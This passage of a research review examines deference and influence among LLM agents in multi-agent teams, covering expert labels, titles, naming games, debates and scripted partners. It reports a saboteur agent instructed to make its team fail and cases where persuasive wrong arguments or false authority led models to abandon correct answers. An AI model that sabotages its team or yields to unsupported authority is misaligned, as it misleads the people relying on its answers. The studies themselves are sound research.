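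Even without a named expert, discussion sometimes gave better models more influence. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and its three partners scored between 12.5% and 15%. The team scored 14% by majority vote without discussion and 28% with discussion. The score alone can't show whether the weaker models recognised GPT-5 as more capable or found its arguments convincing. On MATH-500, discussion added only two points to the majority vote, and the team still scored far below its best member. That team included the oldest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku.

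Pappu and colleagues also tried other ways of organising the discussion, but no team reached the ideal with any of them. One was a standard debate, in which agents repeatedly revise their answers after reading the others'. Debating teams without a named expert scored 80% on GPQA, two points above the best single model.

### Naming the expert gives away the answer

The better scores on the benchmarks are less impressive than they seem, because naming the expert was almost the same as pointing to the correct answer. The researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly. If several were right, they picked one at random. If none was right, they picked the model with the best overall score. By the time a team learned who its expert was, it also had the expert's answer, so a team that always copied the named agent would have scored exactly the ideal.

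Pappu and colleagues stress that they told teams only who had the most expertise on the question, not that the expert was right. On GPQA and MATH-500, the instruction was one sentence calling the agent "the relative expert on this topic". GEPA had rewritten the instructions for the other three tests, and one of them, apparently the one for SimpleQA, described the expert's initial answer as "known to be correct". Naming the expert also closed the largest share of the gap on SimpleQA. That gain mainly shows that the agents usually accepted an answer after being told it was right.

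Nobody could supply such a label in ordinary work without already knowing the answer. A realistic label would name the model that scores best on average, and a team that always followed that model would only match its score. The benchmark experiments did not test how teams respond to that kind of label.

The informed teams' remaining shortfall is also hard to interpret, because what looks like a failure to defer may have been a sensible objection. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave wrong answers to 11.5 questions in every 100 for which the named expert had started with the right answer. The agents had no way to know that the named expert was right whenever any of them was, so an agent that found an apparent flaw in the expert's reasoning had good reason to object.

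Labels can also carry information without giving away the answer. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Kasprova and colleagues showed that explicitly ranking agents by reliability can redirect influence.

### One saboteur

Averaging can also protect a team. In another experiment on the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly. The other agents had no special information. The saboteur did little damage, whatever the team's size, and the researchers suggest that compromise diluted its influence just as it had diluted the expert's.

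Suppose three agents share one ranking and the saboteur submits its exact reverse. If the team averages the four places for each item and sorts the results, the averages are closer together than the original places, but the items stay in the same order, so the saboteur has no effect on the team's ranking. An expert who disagreed as completely with three partners would also have no effect.

The evidence is limited to three runs per condition, and a saboteur who promotes the worst possible ranking is easy to doubt. A more persuasive saboteur can do better. In an example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model had to decide after hearing from five others. Four were copies of itself and gave the right answer, but it sided with the fifth, a larger Qwen2.5 model that argued for a wrong one. In another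 example, the models were all the same size, and one long argument for a wrong answer beat several short, correct ones. These are single cases, but giving more weight to the best-sounding argument makes an agent easier to mislead as well as easier to help.

### Later work on the same problem

Newer studies suggest that teams still have trouble pooling what their members know. In all four subject areas of *TeamGym* (2026), teams in which each agent held some of the decisive facts succeeded less often than a single agent that held all of them. The teams did even worse when the agents had to find those facts in longer documents.

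The closest follow-up has the same lead author as the original study. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) let a team learn how to organise its discussions. One member reads transcripts of the team's work on practice problems with known answers, and suggests changes to the roles, the order of the discussion and who sees what. A program tests the suggestions and keeps up to ten procedures that work well. On a new problem, the team runs all of these procedures, and one member chooses among the resulting solutions.

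A team of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 66.7% on five tests of mathematics and physics. Its best member averaged 48.8%, and always choosing the best of the members' separate answers would have averaged 59.0%. The team could exceed 59.0% because its discussions sometimes produced an answer that no member had given alone. On one competition problem, o3-mini found the method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. The team also had up to ten attempts at each problem, which explains part of its advantage. When o3-mini went through the same procedures alone, using about as much computation, it averaged 58.7%.

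Another team did less well on questions of knowledge and logic. It averaged 72.8%, above its best member's 65.9% but below the 79.6% it would have scored by always choosing the best of its members' separate answers. Its discussions produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of the questions, so the team often chose a wrong answer when it had a correct one.

To find out why teamwork helped more on some tests than others, the researchers showed ten outside models pairs of solutions for each of the eight tests, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the models chose the right one. Psychologists use the term demonstrability for how easily a task's right answer can be recognized. The team generally improved more on its best member in tests with higher demonstrability, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

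This could explain why naming an expert helped so little in the survival tasks. An agent can point to a mistake in a calculation, but it is harder to prove that a heater should be ranked higher or lower, so a compromise looks reasonable. It does not explain why the original teams without a named expert fell furthest below their best member on MATH-500, where errors should be easy to demonstrate.

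## Which model yields when unequal models exchange answers

Outside experiments like these, an agent is more likely to meet a partner with a job title, which may not reflect the partner's ability. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, Barkett (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict.

### Job titles against ability

Barkett adapted an experiment that the sociologists Berger, Cohen and Zelditch published in 1972. They led enlisted Air Force personnel to believe that an unseen partner held a different rank, then asked both to judge whether a rectangle contained more black or more white. Although military rank has nothing to do with eyesight, it affected who deferred to whom.

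In Barkett's version, two language models judge film reviews. Both models read the same review and rate its tone from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each model then reads an introduction to its partner and sees both ratings. It is told that taking the partner's judgement into account is "legitimate and valuable", and then gives a final rating. The models exchange no reasons, and each pair rates only one review. A model counts as deferring if its final rating is more than 0.01 closer to its partner's first rating than its own first rating was.

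The stronger model was GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker one GPT-3.5-turbo, both far behind current models. In some pairs, Barkett called one model the "senior expert and team leader" and the other the "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

| Pair (A and B) | Titles | A defers | B defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | A senior, B junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
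| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | A senior, B junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | A junior, B senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Barkett concludes that capability affects deference more than status does. With equal titles, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to its stronger partner 33.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1-nano deferred to a copy of itself. When both models were identical, calling one junior instead of equal raised its deference by only 15.2 points. Titles that contradicted ability had almost no effect.

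But the 33.8 points come from comparing two different models, and GPT-3.5-turbo may defer more readily to any partner. GPT-4.1-nano's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. With equal titles, it deferred to a copy of itself 42.5% of the time and to the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 75.7% of the time, an increase of 33.2 points.

### Does disagreement signal competence?

Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability. When two unequal models disagree, the weaker one has more reason to think it made a mistake.

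This is sound advice, but it implies that the weaker model should defer more often, and the two models deferred equally often when they were introduced without titles. They also had almost nothing to judge each other by. Without titles, the models were told only that they had a partner, and all they saw of the partner's work was one number, such as a rating of 0.7, which could have come from either model.

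Different models may defer more often than two copies of one model just because they disagree more often. A model can move towards its partner's rating only if the two ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably often agree. If they agreed on 45% of the reviews and deferred on 77% of the rest, the overall deference rate would be about 42%, close to what Barkett found for equal copies.

Models also change their answers without a partner's influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions and then either saw their peers' answers or reconsidered alone. Of the answers that changed after the agents saw their peers', 55.1% also changed when the agents reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. Only 39.4% of the changes came from agents that adopted a peer's answer but kept their own when reconsidering alone. Barkett did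 not have a model rate the same review twice without a partner, so some of the measured deference may be ordinary inconsistency.

The one clear effect of titles in the unequal pairs was that calling GPT-4.1-nano senior cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred 74% to 78% of the time whatever its title. *Belief in Authority* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 12-turn conversations between agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, where agents with authority gained influence mainly by keeping to their positions while the others stayed flexible. An impressive title may therefore do more to make its holder stand firm than to make its partner defer, although it did both between Barkett's identical copies.

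Deference also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Barkett gave the models only credentials in a pilot study, such as a doctorate and years of experience, deference differed by 6 points, too little to rule out chance. The large effects appeared once the instructions stated whose judgement took precedence, so the models may just have been following them. But *Belief in Authority* found that expert roles had more influence than roles with formal authority, so credentials may matter more in a longer conversation.

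### A game with no right answer

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave agents no basis for judging one another. The agents play a naming game in which they choose among meaningless five-letter labels such as "fmhja" and "hdsad". No label is correct, and agents get no reward for agreeing. Their instructions mention other players but do not describe them or reveal which models they run on.

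The main version has 24 agents, eight from each of three models. Each agent has a memory of the last 20 labels it heard. At the start, the researchers fill each memory with a label assigned to that agent's model, so the three groups completely disagree. The game then runs as follows:

```
repeat up to 1,440 times:
    pick a speaker and a listener at random
    the speaker reads its memory and chooses one label
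    the listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest
```

The speaker's memory does not change. The list of permitted labels appears in a new random order each time, so no label gains an advantage from its position. Nearly every game ends with all the agents using the same label, and the researchers record which model started with it.

They ran the game on seven families of models. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's label least often. They also ran games with 12 agents from each of two models, where either label would win half the time by chance:

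| Larger model | Smaller model | Larger model's label won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

Each pairing played 48 games. The effect also appeared in games with just three agents, one from each of three Gemma models. The largest model's label won 50% to 72% of the time, depending on memory length, compared with 33% expected by chance.

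### Why the larger model usually wins

The larger models did not win by ignoring everyone else. In typical games, the agents' memories first became a mixture of all the labels, including those of the model that eventually won. Minegishi and colleagues explain what happened next with a quantity they call assertion strength, *w*, which measures how much an agent exaggerates the majority in its own memory. With two labels, an agent whose memory contains a share *m* of one label chooses that label with probability

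*m* + *w* · *m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1).

An agent with a *w* of 0 repeats labels in the proportions it has heard them. With a higher *w*, it favours the label it has heard more often. The small Gemma 4 E4B (*w* = 2.52) chooses a label 72% of the time when that label makes up 60% of its memory, and the large Gemma 4 31B (*w* = 3.44) chooses it 77% of the time under the same condition.

That difference is enough to tip a game toward the large model's label. Suppose there are equal numbers of both models and 60% of every agent's memory is still its own model's label, so the memories as a whole are evenly split. But the large model's agents choose their own label 77% of the time, and the small model's agents choose the large model's label 28% of the time, so that label makes up about 52% of what everyone hears. It then fills more of the memories, which makes agents choose it even more often.

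For more than two labels, the researchers describe the population with an equation from evolutionary biology. A label spreads when its share of current choices, multiplied by the assertion strength (*w*) of the model that introduced it, exceeds the population's average for that product. From an even three-way split, the label of the model with the highest *w* grows fastest. Chance also affects the outcome, and the smallest model's label won 7% to 9% of games in the model families they analysed this way.

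Assertion strength resembles the stubbornness in the opinion equation, but a stubborn agent keeps returning to its original belief, while an agent with a high *w* amplifies whatever is most common in its memory, even a label that came from its partners. In games that the smallest model's label won, the larger models helped spread it once it had become the most common label in their memories. The same tendency could help spread a mistake in real work.

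The explanation is less certain than the result. Minegishi and colleagues estimated *w* from the same games they use it to explain, so the good fit does not show that *w* can predict the outcomes of new games. They got clear estimates for only three model families, all with public weights. They conjecture that larger models assert the majority more strongly because they are better at in-context learning (picking up a pattern from the text they are given), but they did not test this.

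### Influence without recognition

In the naming game, a stronger model usually prevails even though no agent could have known it was stronger. So when a weaker agent adopts a stronger one's view, that doesn't show that the weaker agent judged its partner to be better.

It isn't clear that capability gives a model influence. Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of nearly the same size from different families. The labels of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, which is not clearly different from chance. They conclude that a model needs a substantial advantage in size to dominate. They also treat size and capability as much the same thing, though their own figures suggest otherwise. The table lists each model's assertion strength and the score its developer reported on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

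| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Assertion strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.2% | 3.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.6% | 3.19 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 69.4% | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 86.7% | 2.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 85.3% | 1.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 82.5% | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69.0% | 3.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 63.7% | 1.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.3% | 0.80 |

Score and assertion strength rise together within each model family, but not across families. Gemma 4 31B scores 16 points higher than Qwen 2.5 32B, yet their labels won almost equally often. Qwen 3.5 9B also scores much higher than Qwen 2.5 32B, but its assertion strength is less than a tenth as large. If those values carried over to a game between the two Qwen models, Qwen 2.5 32B would usually win despite its lower score. The researchers did not run that game, but agents from different companies could easily form such a pair.

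### When one of the answers is right

Agents working on a real task can give reasons for their answers, and one agent may persuade another because its answer is correct. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined exchanges over several turns on both factual and subjective questions. Smaller models usually deferred to larger ones, but larger models deferred more often when the researchers rotated the answers, so a model's identity alone does not explain which one defers. Copies of the same model formed no consistent hierarchy, and changing the agents' instructions changed how they interacted.

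If weaker agents could recognise ability, they should be more open to a much stronger partner than to a slightly stronger one. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, provide some evidence on this from debates between different models. They found that what an agent gains from an honest partner is roughly

gain ≈ κ × partner's advantage × reception.

The partner's advantage is how much better it does than the agent when each does the same task alone, or zero if it does worse. Reception measures how much of that advantage the agent takes up, and κ is a constant. In two tests, the researchers gave the same receiving agent a partner with a larger advantage. The agent gained more, but its reception stayed about the same, so the better partner apparently helped more only because it had more to offer. Two tests can't settle the matter, but this is how agents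 would behave if they couldn't tell how good their partners were.

Models of unequal ability can also make each other less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had teams of three models answer questions separately, then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers twice. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and all three are now old. The table shows the accuracy of the team's majority answer before and after debate on common-sense questions, the academic test MMLU and school mathematics problems.

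| Team | Common sense | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

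On MMLU and mathematics, the team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas improved, as it should if good answers spread from the stronger model. The team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals got worse on all three tests. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU, 24 points more than this team scored after debating. Unequal ability is not the only cause, because three copies of Mistral lost even more on MMLU when they debated each other. Many of the smaller changes in the table are within the margin of error.

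Overall, agents changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, which means they changed their answers without enough regard to which were right. This could happen even if wrong arguments were no more persuasive than right ones. An agent with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones that changed a tenth of each would lose eight right answers and gain at most two. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. When Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, the agents abandoned right answers about as often as before.

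### Good arguments and weak listeners

Weaker agents may also be unable to use a stronger partner's reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In teams of three, each agent first assigned a role to every character. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and each agent could revise its answer after each discussion.

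When gemini-2.5-flash and most of its team started with the same wrong answer about a character, it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. Gpt-5-mini did so 30.0% of the time, but gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. Wu and colleagues interpret this as weak models deferring to the consensus. But these agents already agreed with the majority before the discussion, so the weaker model may just have been worse at finding its own mistakes.

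Wu and colleagues also report what they call a strong model paradox. They had DeepSeek-R1 rate the quality of the agents' arguments. In puzzles with eight characters, teammates who received a good argument from gpt-5-mini ended with the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 93% for good arguments from the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. They suggest that weak models can't tell how good an argument is. But differences between the teammates may explain more of the gap than differences between the two arguing models. Gpt-5-mini was arguing with a medium model and a weak one, while gpt-4.1-mini's teammates included gemini-2.5-flash, one of the strongest models in the study.

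Even so, the agents did much better after these debates. Teams completely solved 17.3% of four-character puzzles before discussion and 69.3% afterwards, and they improved from 3.3% to 36.0% on eight-character puzzles. When a team had no majority on a role, a more capable model, such as GPT-5, decided it, but the agents' individual answers also improved substantially. None of the study's six controlled comparisons had the agents reconsider each character on their own, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the puzzle again.

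Recognising a strong partner would not always help a weak listener. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate in front of less capable judges, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2. Because both debaters were equally strong, a judge could not pick the right side by identifying the more capable one and had to assess the arguments. The model judges were worse than people at using those arguments to correct a mistaken view.

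### Convergence without give and take

Agents can also end up closer together without either of them responding much to the other. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the California Institute of Technology, compared 800 agents with 764 people in a foraging game. Players choose one of nine locations, and those farther out offer more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. After practising alone, two players choose at the same time, without sending messages. They then forage at the midpoint of their choices and share the result equally.

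All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers gave them cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personalities. Like people, paired agents moved closer to each other's usual choices, but the more cautious agent moved further, by an average of 0.67 locations compared with 0.36 for the bolder one. Among people, the bolder partner moved further, by 0.54 locations compared with 0.34.

From round to round, people tended to move partway toward a partner who had just moved closer, and they moved more when the two were farther apart. The agents responded only about a fifth as strongly to distance, and Okada and colleagues could not detect any response by the agents to their partner's last move.

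The rewards may explain why the cautious agents moved more. When foraging alone, agents with cautious personalities earned 7.7 points per round and risk-seeking ones earned 14.7, so a cautious agent had more to gain from going farther out. Okada and colleagues found that agents were more likely to compromise when doing so brought higher rewards. Every agent ran on the same model, so the cautious ones were not deferring to a more capable partner, although their choices alone could have given that impression.

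## Scripted partners: can a model tell a right partner from a wrong one?

When two live models disagree, each reacts to the other, so it is hard to tell what made either change its answer. Experimenters can avoid this by replacing one model with a script. They write the partner's message themselves or reuse one from an earlier run, and only the tested model is free to respond. They can then vary one thing at a time, such as whether the partner is right, who it supposedly is or how sure it sounds.

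The tested model usually answers alone first. If the partner disagrees and one of them is right, four outcomes are possible:

| | Model yields | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Partner right | Corrects its mistake | Keeps its mistake |
| Partner wrong | Loses a right answer | Keeps a right answer |

An experiment with only wrong partners covers only the bottom row, where a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score.

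### The price of standing firm

Hussain and Nielbo measured both rows with the Resistance and Receptivity scores described earlier. They tested 23 open-weight models on three sets of questions and graded more than a million answers. In the basic version, the peers all gave the same answer without reasons.

| Test | Right answers kept against wrong peers (Resistance) | Wrong answers corrected by right peers (Receptivity) |
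|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

On SimpleQA, the models deferred to almost any peer. On MMLU, they accepted most corrections but gave up only a quarter of their right answers. This was probably because they were less confident in their own answers when those answers were wrong. The peers' messages can't explain the difference, since right and wrong peers sent the same kind of message.

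Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies for conformity. The strongest earlier remedy, an instruction to reflect, raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3. They also wrote their own instruction, meant to improve both scores, which told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised Resistance by 4.9 points but lowered Receptivity by 10.7. Adding a dissenting peer with a different wrong answer did little. In a separate test, models gave up 22.8% of their right answers for the group's answer, compared with 15.3% when a dissenter gave the right answer.

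Five of the remedies required an immediate answer. On each test, their average results and the result for no remedy fall close to a single downward-sloping line. Six points is a small number for fitting a line, but the same trade-off appeared in nearly every model when examined separately.

Whether the instruction to reflect helps overall depends on the partner. At the MMLU rates, it helps only if 7.9*q* is greater than 15.3(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right and its partner wrong. This requires *q* to be above 66%. Agent A from the earlier example is right in 73% of its disagreements with agent B, so the instruction would help A slightly and harm B. An agent would therefore need to know whether it was in A's position or B's before it could tell whether to stand firm.

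### Working out the answer first

The sixth remedy was to have the model reason step by step before answering. Across MMLU as a whole, the gains were too small to rule out chance. But in the 20 subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, Resistance rose by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall, neither score changed much. On GPQA, which these models mostly got wrong, reasoning produced the usual tradeoff, raising Resistance by 4.7 points and lowering Receptivity by 10.

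Hussain and Nielbo attribute the exception to the source of the evidence. An instruction can only change how much weight the model gives its own answer relative to its peers', while a successful derivation is new evidence about which is right. They sorted the subjects after seeing the pattern, which could have biased the sorting, but a rater who knew nothing about the study assigned 56 of the 57 to the same groups as they did. The gain in Receptivity may also have little to do with the peers' answers. A model that answers wrongly when it responds quickly but correctly after some reasoning would score as more receptive even if it ignored its peers.

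Step-by-step reasoning helped smaller and older models resist wrong partners, but it also made them less likely to accept corrections. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four models from 2023 and 2024 the answers of six invented peers. When all six were wrong, reasoning cut the loss of right answers from 63.9% to 36.5%.

The paper's title refers to a comparison with mixed groups of peers. Compared with those groups, models gave up right answers 47 points more often when every peer was wrong, but corrected wrong answers only 19 points more often when every peer was right. However, three peers in the mixed groups already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so making every peer right had less room to help. The results for individual models are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed unanimous peers, giving up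 95.5% of its right answers when they were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were right. Gemma-2-9B rarely followed them, with figures of 18.4% and 5.0%.

### Citing the evidence and following the partner

The models in these experiments had only their own knowledge to compare with the partner's answer. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also gave the tested model enough evidence to settle the question. The upstream agent, which works first and passes its draft on, was a real model. The researchers saved its messages, so the wrong ones contained natural mistakes. Five receiving models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, answered questions from five tests with the message hidden, shown as written, or shown with its conclusion reversed.

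Without the upstream agent's message, the receivers could reliably answer 2,667 of the items. The message made them lose 297 of those (11.1%), and the loss reached 32% for one combination of model and test. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the losses and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the upstream agent's wrong answer. In a control test, receivers that reconsidered without a message seldom lost a right answer, so reconsidering did not cause the losses. The messages also fixed errors, and when the receivers had their own evidence, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

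To see what the receivers were following, the researchers reversed the message's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations tested, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they made a wrong one right. In a stricter test, they changed only the final answer and one sentence that stated it, so the rest of the reasoning no longer supported the conclusion. A careful reader could have noticed this, but the change still had a significant effect in four of nine combinations.

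Gong and colleagues had two people read 60 reasoning traces in which a stronger receiver followed a wrong message. The readers agreed almost every time that the model had cited the relevant evidence and then adopted the partner's answer anyway. Birch did much the same in the bookshop when it pointed to the expired certificate and then agreed to undo the update. Neither asking the receivers to reason step by step nor telling them to put the evidence first reliably stopped them from doing this.

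One possible reason is that the model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this in debates between copies of three small models. The researchers stopped an agent right after it read its peers' messages and made it answer immediately. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answers, 65% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that changed their answers while reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52% against 35%.

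Discarding suspicious messages is a risky fix. Removing wrong messages helped, but removing right ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. On a database test where 61% of the upstream answers were wrong, a filter would leave accuracy unchanged if about 66% of the messages it removed were wrong. On a test where only 13% were wrong, that figure rose to 94%. On 22 questions, even a wrong message from the model Kimi K2.6 helped the receiver, usually because the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

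### Labels that say nothing about the answer

Researchers can also keep the scripted answer fixed and change only the partner's identity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time without group labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group.

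These averages cover three kinds of group: AI systems and humans, different model families, and the arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The colour labels reduced conformity the most, to 4.2% for peers of the other colour. Human peers were the only outsiders the models followed about as often as unlabelled peers. Calling the peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%, although safety training does not make an agent better at the tasks, which included judging the lengths of lines.

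A correct ally did not help the model the way it helps people in classic experiments. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and one outsider gave the right answer, conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.4%, higher than when the model heard only wrong answers.

Step-by-step reasoning halved the model's conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of the labels. The model then conformed to peers labelled as its own group 8.1% of the time and to those labelled as the other group 5.6% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the rate for unlabelled peers.

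Every majority in this study was wrong, so it covers only the bottom row of the two-by-two table. A model that dismisses the green group does well here, but it would presumably dismiss the group's correct answers too. Soffer and colleagues similarly note that the models discounted outsiders without checking anything.

### Experts, leaders and track records

Labels such as "expert" and "leader" could be more useful, because they might give some information about who is right. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that studies differ on how much these labels matter.

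In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) added a single sentence to multiple-choice questions, attributing a wrong option to a particular source. The table shows how often each model switched from the right answer to that option.

| Source named in the sentence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
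| Most people | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

The expert had the most influence on every model. By contrast, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), a study of 14 models and 42,000 factual questions, found that accuracy differed by at most two percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts. Hints about hierarchy, such as a user's warning that they would evaluate the response, had similarly little effect. Ni also cites *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which found little effect of claimed expertise across seven model families.

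These results conflict less than they seem to, because the users in Seo and colleagues' study claimed expertise for themselves, while Ravikiran and Vohra attributed the answer to an expert outside the conversation. Seo and colleagues also tested attribution to an outside expert. When the answer was wrong, this lowered accuracy by 16 points, more than any other framing except "we think", which presented the answer as shared by the user and the model and lowered accuracy by 29 points.

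*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) directly compares the influence of a "verified source" with that of a user who claims to be a domain expert. A note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" led seven of eight models to reverse 45% to 88% of their right answers. The user's claim usually had less effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to either.

Ni objects that these experiments changed the wording of the sentence along with the source. His experiment on Qwen3.5-27B changed only the stated source at the start of a note recommending a wrong option. Replacing "another participant" with a professor of the subject or the organiser of the session raised errors by about 10 points, or by about 25 when the note included a persuasive false argument. Error rates for the professor and the organiser differed by less than two points. So the model gave subject knowledge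 no more weight than a position of responsibility, although an organiser might be expected to have the answers.

Gong and colleagues found no clear effect when they relabelled a teammate's message as "unverified tool output" or removed the label, but neither version gave the message any authority. Qu and colleagues used titles of rank, such as "team leader". When they gave one to a single member of a unanimous group, the rates at which models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones each rose by only two or three points. Giving titles to more peers had a larger effect, but the number of peers supporting the titled peers' answer also grew. In live exchanges, Barkett found that titles mattered more when the instructions also stated whose judgement took precedence.

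Yielding to an expert can be reasonable. The models in Ravikiran and Vohra's study got only about half of the questions right alone, and a real expert might well do better. Their accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert named the right option and fell to 30.0% when the experimenters had the expert name a wrong one.

The last two rows of the table test judgement better, because a source that is right 90% of the time deserves more trust than one that is right 20% of the time. Gemma lost the most right answers to the 90% source, but it also responded most strongly to the difference in reliability. Claude responded moderately, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded at all.

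*Who Convinced Whom?* compared the influence of track records and titles. A debating model was told that its peer was either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. By the study's estimates, if the model was evenly split between its own answer and the peer's, a strong record instead of a poor one would raise the probability of the peer's answer from 50% to 64% in Qwen3.5-9B, 71% in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in Gemma 4 E4B. A professor's title instead of a member of the public's description would bring it to 52%, 50% and 69%, respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. These small models therefore gave more weight to track records, the better kind of evidence, though they could not check whether the records were accurate.

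### How sure the partner sounds

Findings on stated confidence also seem to conflict. Seo and colleagues found that confidence was among the framings that mattered most. In Ni's experiment, "the answer is B" caused 16 more points of error than a hedged version of the same note, and 27 more when a false argument followed. But in Hussain and Nielbo's study, peers were less persuasive when they professed great certainty. They overturned 18.6% of right answers on MMLU, compared with 22.8% for peers who simply stated their answer.

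Ni compared plain statements with hedged ones, while Hussain and Nielbo compared plain statements with emphatic ones. Apparently, an agent can lose influence by admitting doubt but doesn't gain any by insisting.

A peer's reasons influence models more than its tone does. *Who Convinced Whom?* estimated that in Qwen3.5-9B a peer's reasoning had about twice the influence of its answer alone. But in Hussain and Nielbo's study, adding a one-line rationale made wrong peers only two points more persuasive on MMLU.

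### Deferring because the answer is too hard to check

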